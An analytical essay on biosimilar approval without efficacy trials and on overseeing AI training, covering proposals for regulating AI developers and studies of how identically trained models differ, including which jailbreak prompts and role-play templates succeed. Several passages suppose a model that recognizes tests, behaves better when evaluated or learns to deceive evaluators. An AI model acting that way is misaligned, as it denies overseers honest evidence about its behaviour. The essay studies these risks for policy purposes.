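Until recently, a biosimilar company usually had to run a comparative efficacy study, in which patients receive either the biosimilar or the original and doctors compare how well they do. In October 2025, FDA published draft guidance that would make this study unnecessary for many products. *The Tests They Are A-Changing* (Koblitz, 2025) quotes FDA's main reason, that an analytical comparison is "generally more sensitive" than a clinical one.

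A simple model shows why this can be true. Suppose a fraction *d*/(*d* + 1) of patients respond to a dose *d*, and doctors give a dose of 9, so 90% respond. If the biosimilar is 10% less potent, the effective dose is 8.1 and 89% respond. A trial with the usual statistical power would need nearly 15,000 patients in each group to detect that difference. In the laboratory, nine batches of each product would be enough to detect a 10-point drop in bioactivity if the standard deviation were about 7 percentage points, as the range for CMAB007's old process implies.

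The draft has three conditions for leaving out the trial:

1. Both products come from clonal cell lines (populations grown from a single cell), are highly purified and can be well characterized.
2. Scientists generally understand how the original's quality attributes relate to its efficacy, and the company can measure those attributes.
3. A study comparing blood levels in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

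The company must still run the blood-level study and assess immune reactions. A drug that acts locally may fail the third condition, and FDA says such a drug may still need an efficacy trial, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study*. An injection into the eye is a likely example.

The second condition is the most demanding. We know which attributes matter partly from the original product's trials and years of use. Better measurement lets the biosimilar company use that evidence, but only after someone has produced it.

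*Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the 23 comments FDA received. Biosimilar companies supported the draft and wanted FDA to go further and make the shorter route the default. PhRMA, the trade association for original manufacturers, objected that FDA's experience comes from a limited set of proteins, such as well-characterized antibodies. It wanted to keep efficacy trials for newer designs, such as antibodies that bind several targets or carry a toxic drug, and said trials might also be needed for products that vary widely by nature or work in poorly understood ways.

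Both sides have money at stake. PhRMA is right that success with simple antibodies is weak evidence about complicated ones, but FDA's conditions already exclude many of the products PhRMA is worried about. The two sides mostly disagree about the burden of proof in doubtful cases. In the comments Eglovitch reports, no one repeats the old claim that a second process can never yield an equivalent medicine.

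A better argument for the trial is that patients respond to everything in the vial, including attributes that nobody measured. *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* (Niazi, 2026) favours dropping most efficacy trials but acknowledges that some regulatory scientists still see them as a safety net. But a trial of several hundred patients would probably miss a reaction as rare as the one to Eprex. It could detect a large loss of efficacy from an unknown cause. Such a loss is most plausible when the product is poorly understood, which is a reason to keep the trial for those products and drop it for familiar ones, roughly as FDA proposes.

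The agency took some time to reach this position. Sarah Yim, who heads its biosimilars office, once said that colleagues needed a lot of convincing before they dropped the requirement even for insulin, according to Citeline's *US FDA Unlikely To Issue Broad Biosimilar Guidance*.

The draft had not been finalized when Niazi's review appeared in April 2026. But FDA has withdrawn the 2015 guidance it would replace, saying that guidance no longer represents its thinking, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study*. In March 2026 the agency also proposed reducing the blood-level studies, which it estimates would save up to $20 million per product, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026). In late August, Yim told a conference in Korea that FDA was moving towards efficacy trials only where there is a scientific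 need, according to An's Newsway report on easing the burden of comparative trials (2026). Canada has gone further, with final guidance in May 2026 that says such trials "are not typically required" when a company can characterize the biosimilar extensively, according to Mondaq's *Health Canada Finalizes Biosimilar Guidance*.

FDA's figures for the cost of efficacy trials vary widely. Koblitz cites an average of $24 million and one to three years per study, while FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* gives a possible saving of up to $150 million and two to four years. The case for dropping the trials doesn't depend on which figures are right, because even a cheap trial is hard to justify if it cannot answer the question.

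### Cell and gene therapies

Measurement has improved much less for some other biologics. In CAR-T therapy, a company takes immune cells from a patient with cancer, inserts a gene that makes them attack the tumour, grows them and usually returns them to the same patient. Each patient's batch is a different mixture of living cells, and the cells multiply and change after the infusion.

Such a product fails the first condition in FDA's draft, because it is neither clonal nor highly purified, and it also has trouble meeting the second. When FDA reviewed tisagenlecleucel, the first approved CAR-T therapy, the potency test measured a signalling protein that the cells release when they meet their target. The results varied so much between batches that reviewers found it hard to relate them to safety or efficacy. A laboratory can precisely count the cells and identify many of their surface proteins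 without knowing which of these measurements predict a patient's recovery.

Gene therapies have a milder version of the problem. Many use the shell of a harmless virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells, and some shells come out of production empty. Laboratories can measure the proportion of empty shells, but it is less clear how much a given change in that proportion affects the patient.

In May 2026 FDA issued guidance on manufacturing flexibility for cell and gene therapies. For antibodies, regulators relax a requirement because a better measurement has replaced it. That can't justify flexibility for cell and gene therapies, so the justification must come from other considerations, such as how ill the patients are, how few batches exist and what other treatments are available. These can be good reasons to accept more uncertainty about a product, but they don't reduce that uncertainty.

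In August 2026, Niazi nonetheless asked FDA to extend the biosimilar approach to follow-on versions of gene therapies and, where the science allows, some cell therapies (Niazi, 2026, *Professor Sarfaraz Niazi of Washington State University Files FDA Citizen Petition*). His proposal would require the second company to show that it can measure the characteristics that matter clinically, and require a separate assessment of any new risks from that company's process. The measurement requirement would be very hard to meet for most cell therapies today.

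### What process control still does for an antibody

For a well-characterized antibody, regulators no longer need the second company to copy the first company's process, but they still need it to control its own. Two of the properties in FDA's first condition depend on that process. Whether a cell line is clonal depends on how the company made its cells, and high purity results from its purification steps. A test on the vial can confirm the purity, but the evidence that the cells came from a single ancestor is mainly in the company's records.

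Process control also connects the batches studied closely with all the later ones. Wang and colleagues ran dozens of tests on nine batches. A company cannot do that for every batch it sells, and routine release testing includes far fewer tests. If the company changes the process again, it has to repeat the comparison. FDA's final guidance of October 2026 on manufacturing changes to biosimilars follows the principles of Q5E, according to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026). A biosimilar company therefore has to justify its changes much as an original manufacturer does.

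The gap between P(S | T and C) and P(S | T) in the earlier inequality narrows as the tests *T* cover more of what matters. For an antibody's structure and binding, the gap may now be small if the batch has been through the full set of tests. It remains wide for contamination, because even a mass spectrometer that can find a single altered amino acid in a sample cannot detect bacteria in an unopened vial.

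## Three views on overseeing how AI models are trained

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that AI training needs oversight for the same reason that biologics manufacturing does. The closest proposals draw on other regulated products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares large AI models with high-risk medical devices, and *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the rules for certifying aircraft. One can build the biologics argument from premises that these and other authors accept.

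The published debate is mostly about what a regulator should examine. Some authors want regulators to follow a model through training. Others want them to test the finished model or the products that companies build on it. A third group wants them to supervise the company, whatever it is training. Most authors accept parts of more than one view.

### Overseeing training

Suppose two models each refuse 10,000 requests for help making a nerve agent. One developer removed the relevant chemistry from the training data, while the other left it in and trained the model to refuse. If a user finds a way around the refusals, the second model can give much more help than the first. The test results are identical, but an overseer could distinguish the two models by their training records.

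This is the best reason to look at training, and research on audits offers a similar one. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and others, distinguishes auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs from auditors who can also examine its weights, or its training data, code and documentation. Documents about training help auditors design better tests. In the nerve-agent example, an auditor who learned that the second developer relied on refusals would focus on ways to get around them.

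The Ada Lovelace Institute based its proposal on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It argues that the most capable models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices, the class that FDA considers riskiest, and that they are more novel and could do as much harm. Under the proposal, developers would tell the regulator before starting a large training run, document the model and its data for both initial training and later fine-tuning, and assess the model's capabilities and risks. Outside auditors would check this work, and the regulator would decide whether the model could go on sale, with the burden of proof on the developer.

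The institute acknowledges that FDA assesses a device for a narrow purpose, which a general AI model lacks. It also acknowledges that high compliance costs could protect the largest companies from competition, and that the regulator might depend on those companies for expertise. The proposal would require less of a regulator than biologics control does. The regulator would know about the training and could demand evidence, but it would make its main decision at the point of sale and would not have to approve a training recipe.

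*Certified Safe* goes further and would require permission to start training. It would apply to models that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which no model had done when the proposal appeared. The developer's application would describe:

- the model's design, its training data and where the developer plans to deploy it
- the timetable and the amount of computation for each stage of training
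- the scores it expects on standard tests at several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model), with a tolerance range for each
- the safety measures during training
- the security of the data centres.

Inspectors would then check that the run matched the application. If a checkpoint scored outside its predicted range, the developer would have to revise its predictions for later checkpoints. If the new predictions were much higher, it would also have to tighten security. The regulator's board could stop the run in extreme cases, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast.

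A developer that predicts 20 scores at each of ten checkpoints makes 200 predictions. Even if its 95% tolerance ranges are perfectly calibrated, about ten scores will fall outside them by chance, and because scores tend to rise and fall together, these misses may come in clusters. A regulator that investigated every miss would waste much of its time. A developer could avoid misses by proposing very wide ranges. *Certified Safe* would allow wide ranges for novel models but would have the regulator reject predictions that the developer cannot justify.

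These checkpoint scores mostly measure what a model can do, so a run could match every prediction while the model learned to deceive its evaluators. Testing a checkpoint, like sampling a bioreactor, is still testing, only earlier. The scheme is closest to biologics control where inspectors check whether the developer used the data and methods it had described. To assess the safety of the finished model, *Certified Safe* relies mainly on experiments after training, which the developer and regulator would plan during the run. The regulator would watch some of these experiments and repeat a sample of them, ideally without telling the developer which ones.

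Another reason for early approval is that a dangerous model is worth stealing even before its developer releases it, so a regulator that first reviews it at the point of sale may be too late. This argument does not depend on the biologics one, because it would hold even if the regulator could learn nothing from training records about how the model would behave.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which Casper wrote with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, defends record-keeping on different grounds. It argues that if lawmakers wait for strong evidence of a risk before they regulate, they may be waiting for evidence that no company has to collect. The paper therefore favours rules that produce information, such as duties to register models, document them and report incidents. It calls these "process" regulations, but they would not tell a company how to train its models. The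 polio vaccine accident of 1955 supports the argument. Manufacturers did not then have to report failed lots. If they had, officials would have had warning that the process was unreliable, even if nobody could explain why.

The most thorough argument for examining development comes from safety engineers. In many dangerous industries, a company must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these mostly argue that a model is safe to release because its developer looked for problems and found none. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for an aircraft's safety.

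Their example concerns a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The developer first asks whether it can eliminate the hazard, and finds that it cannot remove every relevant passage from so much training data. It then trains the model on human feedback to refuse such requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk decides whether to do so. The developer records each decision at the time, so a reviewer can see what it tried, why it thought this would work and what risk it knew about.

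The comparison with aircraft is persuasive about what a safety argument should contain, though less so about how much the argument proves. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate the extra load it will bear, but a developer who adds a month of refusal training cannot make a comparable calculation. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work for AI, and that AI has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements. They also warn about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case only to justify a decision it has already made. Their paper is about how developers should argue for safety and doesn't propose that a regulator license training.

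### Testing the model or its uses

A regulator that inspects a training run has to know what a good one looks like. The FDA could learn this for an antibody because patients had received it in trials. No AI developer has shown by a similar standard that its training process reliably produces safe models. A regulator that approved a process anyway would be certifying a procedure of unknown value. Companies might stop looking for better methods because they already had an approved one, and a developer whose model later did harm could say that it had followed the approved steps.

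On this view, the regulator should examine what the model does. Testing has some advantages for AI that it lacks for medicines. A sterility test destroys the vial, but testing a model leaves it intact, and the developer can copy the weights exactly. Evaluators can therefore send a million prompts to the same model that the public will use, and repeat the tests later. They can do this even if the developer kept poor records or invented a new training method.

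No published source in this debate makes quite this argument. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) comes fairly close to its conclusion, but for another reason. FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and measures its effect against end points, which are outcomes that the company and the agency agree on in advance. A regulator could do something similar for a tool that ranks job applicants, by checking whether the people ranked highest go on to do the job well and whether the tool puts some groups at an unfair disadvantage. But nobody can list all the uses of a general model underneath many such tools, so nobody can agree on all the end points. The institute therefore thinks FDA's approach fits applications best.

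It would require demanding tests. Developers often rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The AI Now Institute objects that the company chooses the methods and measures, and that red-teaming looks only for risks. In addition to checking for risks, FDA asks whether a drug works. A hiring tool that discriminates only slightly is still hard to justify if it is no better than chance at finding good employees.

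The institute wants developers to document their general models, including the training data, so that other people can evaluate the applications. For the general models themselves, it suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide than drug regulation. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. Its conclusions came from a meeting of experts, who did not always agree, according to an earlier memo from the AI Now Institute.

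Application tests would miss some serious harms. Someone who uses a general chatbot to plan a cyberattack isn't using a hiring tool or a medical device, so the regulators of those products would have no reason to notice. A developer may also use a powerful model internally before selling anything, which *Certified Safe* treats as one of the main enforcement problems. A regulator could test the general model too, but it would then face an unlimited list of uses, the problem that made application tests attractive.

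A further problem is that a model, unlike an antibody, may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind will not solve this if the model recognizes them too. Supporters of training oversight can reply that the training records might show whether the developer rewarded the model for looking good to evaluators, but they still have to show that a regulator could recognize the danger from those records.

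### What FDA-style approval requires

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) question whether FDA-style approval would work for AI at all, as much of this debate assumes. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of FDA's power over drugs. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator decides from the results whether the company may continue. The tests and the veto strengthen each other, because companies test carefully when a licence depends on the results.

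They list six conditions that help the system work for medicines:

1. The regulator can identify the product, which for a drug is usually a molecule.
2. It can identify the companies involved. They need patents and run expensive trials, so they are hard to overlook.
3. Tests can detect and measure the risks. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and know how to estimate its probability.
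4. The regulator can see whether a company has carried out the required tests, partly because companies must register experimental drugs before giving them to people.
5. It can see when a company develops or sells a new product. A company would struggle to sell an unlicensed drug through pharmacies and insurers.
6. The industry and the institutions around it make all this practicable. There are few enough companies to supervise, and doctors have professional standards of their own.

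Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets these conditions yet. They consider the lack of well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle. With a new drug, a regulator knows most of the things that could go wrong and can use a large trial to estimate how often they happen. With AI, a regulator may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, or may fail to imagine the harm at all. They compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators use to see whether a financial institution would survive a crisis. The tests regulators ran before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

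It is also unclear what counts as the same product. Another company can fine-tune a model, or connect it to software that lets it do more, and either change may alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell suggest, however, that a new model with nearly the same design and data as an old one might not need to count as new. FDA faced a similar question with the Pompe enzyme, and treated the version made in larger tanks as a separate product. The answer affects how much a regulator can learn from experience. Reports from thousands of patients can be pooled because the patients took more or less the same medicine. If a developer updates its model every month, a regulator has to decide whether an incident in March is evidence about the version on sale in June.

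Enforcement is the other main obstacle in their account. Even drug companies often break their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. AI developers have reasons to withhold information, and their documentation is uneven. But large training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners may be able to detect them. A national rule would still not bind a laboratory in another country, whose model might cause harm across the border.

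Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They point out that the US drug law of 1906 gave the government no power to approve most medicines before sale. That power came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962, as pharmacology and clinical trials improved. They suggest that regulators could begin with lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, and learn from them. They also recognize that if the first severe failure is a catastrophe, regulators may not get a chance to apply what they have learned.

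Biologics are an awkward exception to this history, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge in passing. The 1902 Act worked something like an approval system even though the tests were still poor, partly because it licensed the establishment that made the product.

### Supervising the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan defend a modern version of that approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Most proposals select models for regulation by the amount of computation used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend a great deal on AI research and development. They argue that a threshold for a single model soon becomes outdated, since developers keep finding ways to make models more capable without a larger initial training run. A spending threshold would exempt most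 small companies. It would also let the regulator consider everything a large developer does, including how it uses its models before release.

Much of the risk from a model depends on facts such as who can copy its weights, whether employees can report a problem without losing their jobs, and whether a manager can overrule a failed safety test to meet a launch date. These facts don't appear in the model's weights or its recipe, so a regulator that examines one model at a time may never ask about them. Drawing on safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable a system is, the more it may need a safe organization around it.

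Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug regulation also gives this view some support. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Their comparison with banks shows how closely regulators can supervise companies. US regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures about each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No similar system existed for AI developers when Carpenter and Ezell wrote.

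A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with its likely losses, but nobody has an equivalent figure for an AI company. Without one, supervisors may end up checking instead that the company has the right committees and policies. Good management also cannot make up for ignorance about the technology. Companies other than Cutter also failed to kill the polio virus in 1955, so allowing only careful companies to make the vaccine would not have removed the danger.

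Spending thresholds can also miss small companies. Carpenter and Ezell note that an organization with modest resources may be able to make important changes to an existing model. If the developer of a powerful model publishes its weights, someone spending far less than any threshold can remove its safety training.

Supervising the developer is only partly an alternative to the other two approaches. It determines which companies must answer to the regulator, but not what the regulator should ask them for. The regulator will probably want test results and some training records, so it still needs to know how useful each is.

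### Fitting the biologics argument to AI

The biologics argument can be applied to AI by treating each training run as a batch and the training recipe as the manufacturing process. Batches of a biologic may differ in ways nobody has measured, so process control is used to infer that a new batch is like earlier ones. Developers don't need this inference for copies of the same weights, which are identical, but it becomes useful when they train again.

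The argument would then say that a model from a certain recipe has proved safe in use, that its safety depended partly on properties that tests do not measure, and that the recipe largely determines those properties. A new model from the same recipe would therefore probably be safe too. The five conditions for trusting an untested batch translate roughly as follows:

| For a medicine | For an AI model |
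|---|---|
| Patients received some batches in trials | People used some models from the recipe, and someone measured the harm |
| Process variables under the manufacturer's control determine the attributes that matter | The data, code and settings determine the safety properties |
| The manufacturer repeats the process within validated limits | The developer repeats the recipe, or varies it only within limits it has tested |
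| Staff detect and record deviations | Logs and staff notes reveal departures from the training plan |
| Release tests catch gross failures | Tests of the finished model catch obvious dangers |

The match is best for release tests. A developer can easily find out whether its model gives bomb-making instructions to anyone who asks. To meet this condition, tests need only catch gross failures of this kind, though they would fail even at this if a model hid a serious fault during testing.

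Record-keeping could be better for AI than for medicines. Training software can log every setting and save every checkpoint, while a probe in a bioreactor measures conditions at only one point in the tank. But identifying a deviation requires a written plan to compare against. Suppose engineers change the mixture of data halfway through a run because the scores look disappointing. The log will record the change, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the change was a mistake or a sensible decision unless the developer specified beforehand which changes it would allow. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers may not document some of their internal testing.

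Developers can also specify the exact training data and its order, which no one can do with living cells. This control is useful for safety only if developers know what each input does, and Cutter lacked that knowledge about its vaccine process.

Repetition is the weakest part of the analogy. Antibody manufacturers make the same product repeatedly, whereas *Certified Safe* describes AI developers releasing a new generation of models every one to two years, with changes to the design, data and training. Developers do run many small experiments before a large run, much as a drug company tests virus removal on a miniature version of its equipment. However, success in predicting benchmark scores does not establish that a small model's safety properties predict those of a large one.

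AI has no close equivalent of the clinical trial. A popular model gets far more use than any experimental drug, so its developer can learn a lot about common failures. But there is usually no comparison group, and nobody has agreed in advance which harms to count. Developers learn least from experience about rare catastrophes. If several models were in use for a combined ten years without a catastrophe, this would rule out only rates above about one every three years, at 95% confidence. Even that assumes the models were similar enough to count together.

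### What the three views disagree about

Suppose a developer runs one recipe ten times, changing only the random seed. If all ten models refuse the same requests and make the same kinds of mistake, approval of the recipe is useful evidence about an eleventh. If nine are honest with their users and one is deceptive in a way that the tests miss, the recipe has a one-in-ten failure rate, and inspectors could not reduce it by checking that staff had followed the recipe. A few successful runs would not reveal the problem either, because three in a row would turn out well 73% of the time (0.9³).

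Anyone who wants a regulator to approve training recipes has to believe that a recipe produces consistent models each time it is used. People who would rely on tests can largely ignore this issue, because they test the weights that the developer intends to release. Most of those who favour training oversight fall in between. A record of the data used to train one model may be informative about that model even if another run would have turned out differently.

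They do have to believe that **training records help to predict safety properties**. Let S be the statement that a model is safe, T that it passed its tests, and C that its training record is clean. The record adds to the evidence for safety only if

P(C | S and T) > P(C | not S and T).

A clean record is evidence that a model is safe only if safe models have clean records more often than unsafe models that passed the same tests. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the models that pass are unsafe, and that 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones have clean records. A clean record then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 3%, while a bad record raises it to about 30%. With these figures, inspection would be much better at picking out models to investigate than at reassuring anyone about the rest.

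Supporters of training oversight expect a large difference between the two groups, and they can add that a record's content matters as well as its cleanliness, as in the nerve-agent example. Sceptics want to see cases in which the records would have exposed a danger that good tests missed. Those who would supervise the developer can also use the records to judge how well the company is run, because one that repeatedly ignores its own training plan may be badly run even if none of the lapses made a model less safe.

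The remaining disagreement is about whether evidence about one model carries over to the next. Suppose experts test a model for three months, the public uses it for six more, and the developer then releases an update. If none of the earlier evidence applies to the update, the developer has to start again, and with frequent updates the regulator will always be judging a model that is about to be replaced. If most of the evidence applies, the regulator can concentrate on what changed, but a series of small changes could then add up to a large one, a risk Wang and colleagues saw in a biosimilar.

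Testers can partly solve this problem by rerunning their automated tests on every version, which is fairly inexpensive, but they cannot quickly repeat six months of public use. Supporters of training oversight hope that records of the change would show which old results still hold, just as a drug company's description of a process change helps FDA decide which studies the company must repeat. Those who would regulate the developer infer how a company will handle its next model from its record with past ones. That inference is weaker if the next model can fail in ways the company has never had to deal with.

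## Whether the same training recipe gives the same model

An antibody manufacturer has to show that each new batch matches the earlier ones, whereas an AI developer makes one set of weights and copies it. Copying is exact, and anyone who has the file can check it by computing a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. A company that runs a model in fifty data centres can quickly confirm that all fifty copies are identical, which a drug company could not do for fifty vials.

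Tests on one copy therefore apply to every other copy, which removes one of the main reasons for process control. But a drug company that has made 200 batches of an antibody knows how much they vary, while a developer that has run a recipe once can't tell whether the resulting model is typical. The case for approving recipes depends on how much models trained with the same recipe vary, and nobody seems to have published that figure for any of the largest models.

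### Three ways in which two runs can match

A second run of a recipe might produce exactly the same weights. It might produce different weights but similar average scores on standard tests. Or the two models might have similar safety properties, so that both refuse the same requests and are equally honest with users.

Identical weights guarantee the other two kinds of match, but models with similar scores can fail on different requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests, so both score 95%. If their failures are unrelated, they will share only two or three on average, and a list of one model's failures will be nearly useless for fixing the other.

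This problem is usually called underspecification, a name that comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained with different random seeds could have nearly the same accuracy but give different predictions on individual cases and score differently on measures of bias. Developers choose recipes largely by test scores, so they may not notice these differences.

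### Where the differences come from

The random seed is the obvious source of variation, because it sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds have different weights from the first step.

Runs with the same seed can also drift apart, because computers round numbers. In double precision, a standard 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

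The same three numbers give different totals when added in different orders because the computer rounds after each addition. Training usually uses number formats with far fewer digits, so its rounding errors are much larger. The processors that train AI models split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition can depend on which unit finishes first, how many chips are in use and which software version is running.

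Rounding can change a model's answers even when the weights are identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The lab set the model to always choose the most probable next token, which should have removed all randomness, but the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

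The answers differed because a server processes several users' requests together and splits up its sums differently depending on how many it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

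During training, each rounding error affects the next update to the weights, which affects the one after that. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs. A change early in training reliably led to a different final model, but the effect dropped off quickly for changes made later.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because the model learns from its own answers. If a rounding error changes one token, the rest of the answer may change, and so may its score and the resulting update. Developers tend to use one program to generate the answers and another to adjust the weights, and the two programs round differently. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this mismatch, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training remained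 stable when the lab either applied a standard statistical correction or made the two programs produce identical results.

### Average scores and individual answers

The largest differences between runs often don't appear in the average score. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the fullest public sets of replicate runs. It covers language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each. All the runs used the same text and settings, and runs of the same size differed only in their random seed.

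Average scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly stable, but models trained from different seeds often answered the same question differently. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 for two models that agree no more often than chance and 1 for two that always agree. Between seeds it settled at about 0.5. On a question with four options, where chance agreement is 25%, two models with that kappa choose the same option about 62% of the time.

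Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers. Their training error suddenly jumped, and they finished with scores unlike those of the other eight. Someone who had made only three of those ten runs would have had a 47% chance of seeing neither outlier.

Some apparent differences between models are noise in the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested each of nine fixed models 20 times, changing only the randomness in how answers were generated. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on two small mathematics tests, one with only 30 questions. A careful comparison of training runs has to remove this noise first. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did so by always taking the most probable token, then repeated one post-training recipe with new seeds. Scores still varied between training runs, by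 about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote for a test.

An average can also hide a split into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into one cluster that had learned a general method and another that mostly failed, with few runs in between.

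Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a test of English grammar. The training examples fitted two rules for turning a statement into a question, only one of which is correct English. Of 80 six-layer networks, most applied the correct rule to every new sentence, but some always applied the wrong one. The wrong rule persisted in some runs even when all the other training sentences favoured the right one.

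Their experiment on a real language model was less direct. Training 80 models from scratch would have cost too much, so they replaced the final layers of a Qwen model with random weights 80 times and trained each version further, which meant the versions shared most of their history. With half a billion weights and a certain mixture of data, some versions learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format and others scored close to zero. Training error varied smoothly across the 80 runs, with no sign of two groups.

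If honesty worked like the grammar rule, the same recipe could usually produce an honest model but occasionally produce a deceptive one with the same average scores. Nobody has shown that honesty works this way. But the experiments make it risky to assume that an important property will vary only slightly between runs just because the training error varies only slightly.

### Seeds and jailbreaks

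Few researchers have repeated initial training to see how it affects safety. The most direct study is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 public models of a billion weights each, which came from three initial training runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each of these models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. For each pair of models, they measured the correlation between these rates across the prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would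 mean that the same prompts worked on both models to the same relative degree.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same initial training run, with post-training repeated | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, with initial training repeated | 0.844 |
| The same data, with a new seed for initial training | 0.811 |
| The same safety training only, with different data | 0.779 |

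Repeating the initial training on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as using different data. The pattern held for all 25 datasets.

The 0.844 comes from a smaller experiment on one set of data, for which a new seed gave 0.814. Chang and colleagues retrained one of the public models twice, using the same starting weights and the same data order. These reruns resembled the original only slightly more than a run with a new seed did. The two reruns used the same type of hardware and the same software, yet their correlation with each other was only 0.851. Recording the seed therefore does little to make a run repeatable unless the developer also controls the rounding.

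These results concern *which* prompts succeed, and they seem to weaken the case for approving recipes. The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49% of the variance between models, though the 95% interval is wide, from 12% to 70%. The particular initial training run accounted for 32% and the repeat of post-training for 19%. On these estimates, about half of the variance in overall failure rate came from something a regulator could have read in a description of the data.

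Even models from different runs had much in common. They tended to refuse the bluntest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model trained on the same data in another run.

The differences matter more to someone looking for a model's weak points. Some of the prompts used one of 91 standard templates, such as a role-playing story into which an attacker can insert any request. When post-training was repeated, the same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs. When initial training was repeated, this fell to 27%. A developer that retrains a model would have to repeat much of its red-teaming, even if it changed nothing in the recipe.

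Comparing recipes is also unreliable when only one model is trained with each. Chang and colleagues compared single models trained on two different data sets to see which data gave safer models. In 23% of cases, the result was the opposite of what they found by comparing all six models trained on each data set.

The study's labelling program missed many refusals. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 53%, which an audit reduced to 28%. Two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and still found that models from the same initial run were more alike, though the margin was uncertain. The post-training also stopped before the reinforcement learning stages, so the 19% for post-training may be too low for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

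### Repeating only the later stages

Later stages of training are cheaper to repeat, and more researchers have repeated them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

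Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide evidence on much larger models. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code can make it hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein tested for this effect in 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, and used two seeds for each. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code and scored the answers from 0 to 10. The results for some of the models were:

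| Model | Gap with the first seed | Gap with the second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
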